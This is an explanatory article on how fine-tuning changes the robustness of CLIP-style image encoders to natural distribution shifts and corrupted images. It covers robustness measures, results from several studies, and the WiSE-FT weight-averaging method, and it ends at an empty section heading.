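# How fine-tuning affects the robustness of CLIP-style encoders to corrupted images

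## CLIP-style encoders, corrupted images and how robustness is measured

A CLIP-style encoder is a neural network that converts an image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Engineers train it together with a text encoder to match images from the web to their captions. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such an encoder can sort images into categories without training on that task, and it keeps much of its accuracy when the images change in style or setting, for example from photographs to sketches.

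To raise accuracy on one task, people usually fine-tune the encoder by training it further on labelled images of that task. This often lowers accuracy on images that differ in style or setting from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may affect accuracy differently on corrupted images, such as photos blurred by movement, grainy from poor light or damaged by compression. Researchers test the two cases on different image collections and score them with several measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

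### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the subjects roughly balanced. At first they trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because many different texts can accompany the same image, so they switched to the easier problem of matching each caption in a batch to its image.

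In symbols, a batch holds $N$ pairs $(x_i, s_i)$ of an image and its caption. The image encoder $g$ and the text encoder $h$ each produce a vector, and dividing each vector by its own length gives $u_i$ for the image and $v_i$ for the caption. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings, $N$ are real and $N^2 - N$ are wrong. The contrastive loss is

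$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( \log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j \cdot v_i/\tau}} \right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption of image $i$, out of all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. Training lowers $L$ by raising the similarity of correct pairs relative to incorrect ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. A model that spread its probability evenly over such a batch would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

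Many image classifiers get part of their robustness from augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random. The only augmentation in CLIP's training was a random square crop. No noise or blur was added, so whatever CLIP learned about corrupted images came from those already on the web.

OpenAI trained eight sizes of CLIP. Research on fine-tuning often uses the vision transformers among them, which process an image as a grid of small patches. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter before the slash gives the model's size (B for base, L for large) and the number after it gives the patch width in pixels. The best model, ViT-L/14@336px, was trained further on larger images.

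### Classifying with and without further training

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching ability. For each of $k$ classes, the user writes a description $s_j$, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the text encoder turns it into a vector $h(s_j)$. These vectors become the columns of a matrix $W_{\text{zero-shot}}$, and the scores for an image $x$ are

$$f(x) = g(x)^{\top} W_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

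The model predicts the class with the highest score. Each score is a linear function of the image's features, as in the last layer of an ordinary image classifier, but the weights come from descriptions of the classes rather than from labelled examples.

The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. ImageNet, the standard collection for this research, has 1,000 classes, including both the bird and the machine called "crane", which the bare class name cannot distinguish. Radford and colleagues found that placing each name in the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an older, widely used network that needed ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images to reach that accuracy.

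Where labelled images are available, there are two common ways to use them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write the classifier as $f(x,\theta) = g(x, V_{\text{enc}})^{\top} W_{\text{classifier}}$, where $V_{\text{enc}}$ stands for the encoder's weights, $W_{\text{classifier}}$ for those of the final layer, and $\theta$ for both together. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct label, plus an optional penalty on the weights:

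$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

In linear probing, $V_{\text{enc}}$ stays frozen and only $W_{\text{classifier}}$ changes. In end-to-end fine-tuning, all the weights may change.

End-to-end fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on the task itself, but linear probing makes a loss of accuracy easier to diagnose. Linear probing doesn't change the features the encoder computes for a sketch, so any loss of accuracy on sketches must come from the new classifier. After end-to-end fine-tuning, the cause may be the classifier, the features or both. Radford and colleagues preferred to evaluate their encoders with linear probes because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide weaknesses left by pretraining.

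### Test images that differ naturally

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides robustness tests into two families. A natural shift uses unmodified images that differ from the reference set, while a synthetic shift uses existing images that have been altered to test a model. Five natural shifts derived from ImageNet became the usual test for CLIP-style encoders. The accuracies below are for zero-shot ViT-L/14@336px and come from Wortsman and colleagues.

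| Test set | Images | Classes | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | Photographs from the web | 1,000 | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | A fresh collection made by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 1,000 | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures | 200 | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 113 shared with ImageNet | 70.0% |
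| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 | 77.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because choosing among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R is easier than choosing among 1,000. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R therefore does not mean that it recognises paintings better than photographs. Taori and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each test set with the part of ImageNet that covers the same classes.

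ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular network misclassified, so models less accurate than that network score close to chance (0.5%) on it. For models more accurate than that network, each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Progress on ImageNet-A can therefore look much faster than progress on the other datasets.

### ImageNet-C

The standard test of synthetic corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running 15 algorithms over ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

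- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the algorithms add random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images in the Gaussian noise set also have slight compression damage.

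Researchers are asked not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model copes with damage it has not met. Training with other distortions is allowed, though in practice the two can be hard to separate. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that one model with a smaller pretraining set beat a CLIP-style encoder on ImageNet-C. They attributed this to the better-performing model's training recipe, which already varied brightness and contrast.

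The original score for ImageNet-C is an error rate relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the share of images misclassified at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Much of the work on CLIP instead reports plain accuracy, sometimes averaged over all five severities and sometimes only at severity 5. These reporting choices alone can make figures from different studies differ widely.

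Robustness to corruptions is a poor guide to robustness to natural distribution shifts, and vice versa. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and compared their robustness to corruptions with their robustness on ImageNetV2, adjusting both for ordinary accuracy. Among the non-standard models, the correlation was 0.24. Their collection predates CLIP, so the figure does not directly apply to CLIP-style encoders, but it is a good reason not to infer how fine-tuning affects robustness to blur from how it affects performance on sketches.

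### Four measures of robustness

The reference accuracy of a model $f$, $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)$, is its accuracy on unshifted test images from the distribution used for fine-tuning, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$ is its accuracy on shifted or corrupted images. Researchers summarise robustness in four ways.

**Absolute accuracy** is $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$ itself. It matters most to someone who has to choose a model for use.

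**Change from the pretrained model** is $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f_0)$, where $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues call this relative robustness. Hwang and colleagues average it over several test sets, and chose it because it lets them compare fine-tuning methods and pretraining datasets directly. The result depends on the choice of $f_0$. In most of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, $f_0$ had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas other studies start from the zero-shot classifier. With a zero-shot starting point, the choice of templates also changes the starting accuracy, by almost five points on ImageNet itself.

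**Accuracy retention** is $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)/\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)$, the share of reference accuracy that survives the shift. It can fall simply because reference accuracy has risen.

**Effective robustness** compares a model with what one would expect from its reference accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy under shift of an ordinary model whose reference accuracy is $x$. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy under shift against reference accuracy for 78 standard ImageNet models, rescaled both axes with the logit function, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted a straight line. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and closely for ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$). A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. Zero-shot CLIP models were the first to score well above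 the line across all five natural shifts.

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose that, for some shift, an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer are one third of its odds on the reference images. (On logit axes this is a line with slope 1.) An ordinary model with 75% reference accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. Under the shift these become 1 to 1, so $\beta(75\%) = 50\%$. With 90% reference accuracy, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so $\beta(90\%) = 75\%$. Now take a pretrained model and fine-tune it:

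| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| Absolute accuracy under shift | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Accuracy retention | 93% | 87% | −7 points |
| Expected accuracy under shift, β | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +20 points | +3 points | −17 points |

The fine-tuned model classifies eight more of every hundred shifted images correctly than the pretrained model does, so it is the better choice for practical use. But an ordinary model trained only on the reference data would do nearly as well under the shift if it had the same 90% reference accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore improved accuracy under shift but reduced robustness, because it removed most of the pretrained model's advantage over ordinary models with the same reference accuracy.

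Effective robustness can also make a worse model look more robust. If a bad training run left the model with 50% reference accuracy and 48% under shift, $\beta$ would be 25% and $\rho$ would be +23 points. This $\rho$ is higher than the pretrained model's, even though the damaged model is less accurate on every kind of image. Taori and colleagues therefore count an intervention as useful only if it improves both effective robustness and absolute accuracy under shift.

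The first ImageNet-C results already showed this kind of disagreement. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, with an mCE of 76.7 compared with 100. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean images before comparing them, the newer networks appeared slightly less robust than AlexNet. Nearly all the improvement on corrupted images had come from better recognition in general.

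### Zero-shot CLIP as corruption gets worse

Zero-shot CLIP is much more fragile on ImageNet-C than its results on natural shifts might suggest. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ViT-B/16 fell from 67.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images to an average of 24.5% at severity 5, keeping 36% of its clean accuracy. For most corruptions, the drop was noticeable even at severity 1. Severity 5 is an extreme test, and *SwordBench*, a 2026 benchmark for methods that edit image representations, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object.

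Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that as corruption becomes more severe, the encoder's vectors for different images grow more alike, and the average vectors of different classes move closer together. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar test built from small images, the spread between class averages had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across 76 combinations of corruption and severity. They argue that the encoder represents the corruption as well as the object. All the vectors have the same length, so when fog adds a shared component to them all, less of that length is left for the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. The correlation does not prove this, and the supporting mathematics assumes a simplified two-class model, but the explanation does account for why the vectors of different classes move closer together.

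There is some dispute about what ImageNet-C measures in CLIP-style encoders. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train such encoders, and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur and compression damage. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the damage rather than an ability to cope with something new. Maharana and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that low scores arise because pretraining did not prepare the encoder for such images. Both could be right if mild damage is common on the web and severe damage is rare. The objection of Li and colleagues matters less when comparing one encoder before and after fine-tuning, because both versions saw the same web images in pretraining. A fall in accuracy then shows that fine-tuning has reduced the model's ability to handle damaged images, however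 it gained that ability.

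## Evidence that fine-tuning lowers accuracy under natural shifts

The first evidence came from the paper that introduced CLIP. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen features of their best model, using ImageNet's training images. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on seven natural shifts fell slightly.

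That average combines gains and losses. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet. It fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9), and did not change significantly on two sets of video frames. Radford and colleagues inferred that training on labels mainly improves accuracy on images similar to the labelled ones.

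Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to smaller training sets, from one labelled image per class up to 128. With 16 images per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust under shift. Effective robustness shrank further as the training set grew, and was mostly gone with all of ImageNet. The encoder was frozen, so the new classifier must have caused the loss. One possible reason is that a classifier fitted to ImageNet can rely on patterns that predict the label only in that dataset, which the zero-shot classifier has had no chance to learn. Radford and colleagues raised this explanation but had no confident answer. They also didn't know whether end-to-end fine-tuning would have the same effect, or whether CLIP's robustness came from captions or from its varied data.

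*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images with ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes that such narrowly trained CLIP models typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy under shift, even when used zero-shot. Captions and zero-shot classification are therefore not enough to make a model robust. It also needs broad pretraining data, and fine-tuning can reduce the robustness gained from that data.

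### How robustness changes during training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Most of their models came from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of image classifiers pretrained on labelled images without captions. The pretraining set was ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. They also used six older networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and trained some of the same architectures from random weights for comparison.

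The pretrained models rose above the line for ordinary models partway through fine-tuning, then sank back towards it. The randomly initialised models never rose significantly above it. By the end of training, the pretrained models had lost their advantage on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set. The ImageNet-trained model that lost its advantage on ImageNetV2 kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and Andreassen and colleagues could not explain why. The pattern was similar whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer.

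Accuracy under shift kept rising during fine-tuning while effective robustness declined. Most of these models started with a new, untrained classifier, so their accuracy began near chance and could hardly fall. The experiment therefore shows that the models lost an advantage over ordinary models, not that they became less accurate.

The mid-training peak is partly a product of the measure. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line for ordinary models as

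$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(x) - 0.4896$$

By this formula, an ideal model that is exactly as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 12.0 points at 50% and 9.8 points at 85%. Even this model's effective robustness would rise and then fall as its accuracy increased. When Andreassen and colleagues divided each model's effective robustness by this ideal value, most of the peak disappeared and the trend during fine-tuning was mostly downward.

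Pretraining data affected the height of the peak. With one BiT architecture, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose as the number of JFT pretraining images increased to 32 million, then levelled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect it levelled off because every model received the same number of training steps. More diverse pretraining sets also generally gave higher peaks, except with the smallest BiT model. Training on ImageNet between pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

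The choice of fine-tuning images also affected robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness but lower final accuracy than the random ones. They may have improved robustness because they are more varied or look more like CIFAR-10.1.

Robust models also correctly classified some images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. These images made up 4.8% of the ImageNet test set. A BiT model stopped at its peak robustness got 10% of them right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images the BiT model got right by hand and found no common feature.

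They then tried several ways to keep the advantage until the end of training:

- **Replaying pretraining images.** Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept it at 63%, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 did not improve, even with 100 batches of ImageNet for each batch of CIFAR-10.
- **Reusing the pretrained classifier.** They matched CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so that training could start from the existing final layer. This made no significant difference.
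- **Holding the classifier near its original weights.** A weak penalty on changes to the final layer did not help, and a strong one prevented high accuracy.
- **Removing easy images during training.** This had no effect on robustness at high accuracy.

The replay result is the most informative because it shows that a model can retain much of its ability on its pretraining task and still lose its robustness. But these experiments used ordinary classifiers and a single small shift, and the weight penalty covered only the final layer. They do not rule out that similar methods might work when applied to a whole CLIP-style encoder.

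### End-to-end fine-tuning of CLIP

To test what Radford and colleagues had left open, Wortsman and colleagues started from the zero-shot classifier and trained all the weights of ViT-L/14@336px on ImageNet for ten epochs. They also fitted their own linear probe. The zero-shot figures below come from their rerun and differ slightly from those OpenAI reported.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | End-to-end | End-to-end minus zero-shot |
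|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | +9.6 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | +6.3 points |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | −9.2 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | −3.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | −5.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | −12.3 points |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | −4.8 points |

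The gain on ImageNetV2 makes the drop in average accuracy look smaller. Without that dataset, the average falls from 74.2% to 66.6%. According to the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model with 76.6% ImageNet accuracy should score about 64.7% on ImageNetV2, and one with 86.2% should score about 76.9%. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning its advantage over an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy, therefore fell from about 5.8 points to roughly zero. With the linear probe, it fell to about 0.3 points.

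A new classifier was therefore enough to remove the advantage on ImageNetV2. The large falls in absolute accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A appeared only when the encoder changed as well. Fine-tuning can change the encoder a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of the smaller ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The two sets of features had a similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical apart from rotation and overall size.

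Fine-tuning raises accuracy under some natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to recognise land use in satellite images, then tested it on images from different places and times than the training images. Accuracy in the worst-scoring region rose from 23.8% zero-shot to 46.0% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 95.9%. Fine-tuning can thus help under shift when the pretrained model is weak at the task, or when the new images closely resemble the training data.

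Some apparent losses may also come from mismatched labels. A linear probe trained on ImageNet scored 66.5% on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, compared with 95.8% for zero-shot CLIP. The frames come from videos labelled with broad categories such as "person", for which ImageNet has no equivalent. Radford and colleagues note that an ImageNet classifier has to predict "person" through classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. A zero-shot classifier can use the word "person" directly.

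### Why ImageNet validation misses the damage

Engineers usually choose training settings by accuracy on held-out images from the target task, but this can miss large differences in robustness. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs with learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

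Validation on ImageNet alone can even favour the less robust model. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8 points. Wortsman and colleagues found similar trends with stronger augmentation.

The validation images come from the same distribution as the training images, so a pattern that works only on ImageNet also raises the validation score. If fine-tuning damages features that help to recognise sketches but matter little for photographs, the validation score barely changes. The problem extends beyond CLIP. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy under shift. On such datasets, choosing models by their accuracy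 on the training distribution will miss the most robust ones.

Published results for ViT-B/16 show the same problem. Wortsman and colleagues reported 81.3% on ImageNet and 36.7% on ImageNet-A after standard fine-tuning, and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives almost identical figures. Morelli and colleagues list a standard fine-tuned ViT-B/16, taken from earlier work, that also scores 81.3% on ImageNet but reaches 44.5% on ImageNet-A. This model's average accuracy over the four shifts that all three papers cover is more than four points higher than that of the other two and almost equal to that of zero-shot CLIP, so a reader who saw only this result might conclude that fine-tuning barely lowers accuracy under natural shifts.

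Andreassen and colleagues found that the learning rate made little difference to how effective robustness rose and fell as they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. At every rate they tried, the effective robustness had vanished by the end of training. Wortsman and colleagues instead compared CLIP models after fine-tuning, and these models had started with much more robustness to lose.

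*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) proposes a validation score, gF1, for choosing learning rates and stopping points when labelled images are scarce. In its experiments, encoder learning rates from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ worked well on both familiar and shifted images. These rates are well below the $3\times10^{-5}$ that Wortsman and colleagues used by default, but the few-shot experiments used smaller training sets, so the rates are hard to compare directly.

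### Results on other encoders

The size of the loss varies widely between encoders. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned two CLIP-style models from Google, ALIGN and BASIC-L. BASIC-L's average accuracy over the five shifts fell from 84.1% to 76.3%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. ALIGN's average rose from 74.6% to 75.0%, but only because it gained ten points on ImageNetV2. Its average over the other four shifts fell by about two points. The average for a vision transformer pretrained on JFT's labels, without captions, rose from 65.3% to 69.8%.

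These differences may reflect the training settings as much as the encoders. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN and the JFT model at a maximum learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, one sixth of the rate they used for CLIP. Their experiments on ViT-B/16 show that lowering the rate by about this factor can preserve several points of accuracy under shift.

The loss also occurs in newer encoders. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style encoder that Google released in 2025. ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.8%, while average accuracy over four shifts (excluding ObjectNet) fell from 71.8% to 60.5%. Accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 75.1% on ImageNet-R and from 55.2% to 37.4% on ImageNet-A. This fall is larger than any in the older results for CLIP, ALIGN or BASIC, even though SigLIP 2 started with higher zero-shot accuracy than CLIP's ViT-B/16 on each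 of these test sets.

These results do not establish that newer encoders are more fragile, because the training settings also differed. Morelli and colleagues trained for ten epochs with batches of 32 images, or about 400,000 weight updates. Wortsman and colleagues used batches of 512 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, or about 25,000 updates, at three times the learning rate. The SigLIP 2 run also did poorly on ImageNet itself, since the same encoder reached 85.3% when Morelli and colleagues restricted how its features could change. Gentler fine-tuning might have lost less accuracy under shift and scored higher on ImageNet too.

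### Why these studies left out corrupted images

Andreassen et al. and Wortsman et al. excluded synthetic corruptions because they considered natural shifts more realistic. Wortsman et al. limited this claim to settings where nobody is actively trying to fool the model. Andreassen et al. also cited an earlier finding by Taori et al. that several methods that protect against synthetic shifts do not help with natural ones.

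These reasons support testing on natural shifts but do not justify ignoring corruption, because cameras produce blur and noise without any adversary. The failure of corruption defences on natural shifts also gives no evidence of how fine-tuning affects a CLIP-style encoder's existing accuracy on corrupted images.

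## The case for averaging fine-tuned and original weights

The fine-tuned CLIP model is better on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the original is better on paintings, sketches and unusual photographs. On one view, people lose robustness because they discard the original model after fine-tuning. If the two models' knowledge is complementary, averaging their weights might produce a single model that keeps the strengths of both.

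Wortsman and colleagues turned this idea into a method called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). Unlike an ordinary ensemble, which runs several models and combines their outputs, a weight-space ensemble combines the models' weights into a single model to run.

### How WiSE-FT works

The method has three steps:

1. **Build the zero-shot classifier.** The text vectors for the class descriptions, scaled by CLIP's temperature, become the final layer. The encoder and this layer together have weights $\theta_0$.
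2. **Fine-tune it.** Ordinary training on labelled images starts from $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_1$.
3. **Average the two sets of weights**, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). Trying another value requires no further training. $\theta_0$ has to be a working classifier with the same layers as $\theta_1$. If fine-tuning started from a random final layer, the average would mix trained final-layer weights with random ones.

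When only the final layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The features $g(x)$ are then identical in both models, and the scores are linear in the classifier's weights:

$$g(x)^{\top}\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^{\top}W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^{\top}W_1$$

This does not hold once the encoder changes too, because a deep network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. A toy network with two weights, $f(x) = abx$, is enough to show the difference. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $(a_0, b_0)$ to $(a_1, b_1)$, the averaged network multiplies $x$ by

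$$a_\alpha b_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,a_0b_0 + \alpha\,a_1b_1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0)$$

The first two terms are the average of the outputs, and the third is an extra term that can move the result far from that average. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give $f(x) = x$, but their average is $(0, 0)$, which outputs zero for every input. The extra term is small if both weights have moved only a little. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so no formula this simple applies, and only experiments can show whether an average will work.

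### Results with an equal mix

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the images the model will meet. For ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned end-to-end on ImageNet, this gave a model that beat both of its parents on every test set:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 | Gain over the better parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% | +0.6 points |
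| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% | +2.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% | +0.4 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% | +3.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% | +2.0 points |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% | +2.2 points |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% | +3.5 points |

Averaging only the classifiers, with the encoder frozen, gave 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 75.9% under distribution shift. The linear probe alone had scored 85.2% and 72.6%, so in this case averaging raised accuracy under shift by 3.3 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points.

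The method also helped on tasks other than ImageNet. On satellite images from new places and times, accuracy in the worst-scoring region rose from 46.0% after fine-tuning to 49.5% after averaging. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose from 95.9% to 97.6%. Averaging also improved accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself for all seven datasets that Wortsman and colleagues tried. For example, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.9% to 84.6% on a set of textures. This is surprising because fine-tuning directly optimises accuracy on that task, and averaging moves the weights part of the way back toward their original values.

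An equal mix was not always the best choice for other encoders:

| Encoder | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, averaged | Shifts, zero-shot | Shifts, fine-tuned | Shifts, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 88.2% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| BASIC-L | 87.5% | 87.9% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% |
| ViT-H/14 trained on JFT | 85.4% | 82.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% | 72.1% |

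ALIGN and the JFT model lost about two points on ImageNet. BASIC-L kept its ImageNet accuracy but fell slightly below its zero-shot accuracy under shift. BASIC-L reached its highest average accuracy under shift, 85.0%, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2. For the JFT model, $\alpha = 0.8$ kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's and gained 2.2 points under shift.

Averaging also limits the harm from poorly chosen training settings. It recovered the accuracy under distribution shift that ViT-B/16 lost when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues also varied the learning rate, number of epochs, stopping point and regularisation strength, but no resulting model beat the best averaged ones on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts. The only other method that did as well was also a form of weight averaging.

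### Why averaging does not wreck the network

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually doesn't work. As in the toy example, the networks may compute similar functions with incompatible weights, and their average then does no better than an untrained network. But earlier work found that when two models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, error often stays low along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

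Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between the original model and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five natural shifts, and for every $\alpha$ they tried,

$$\text{Acc}(\theta_\alpha) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of choosing between the two models at random for each image, using the fine-tuned one with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this random choice would give 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under distribution shift, while the averaged model scored 86.8% and 76.9%.

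Linear mode connectivity explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it is more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned network. Error could stay low along the path between their weights while accuracy changed linearly from one network's to the other's, in which case the averaged network's accuracy would fall between the two. Wortsman and colleagues left open how error changes along the path and how error on ImageNet relates to error under distribution shift.

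### Why the average can beat both parents

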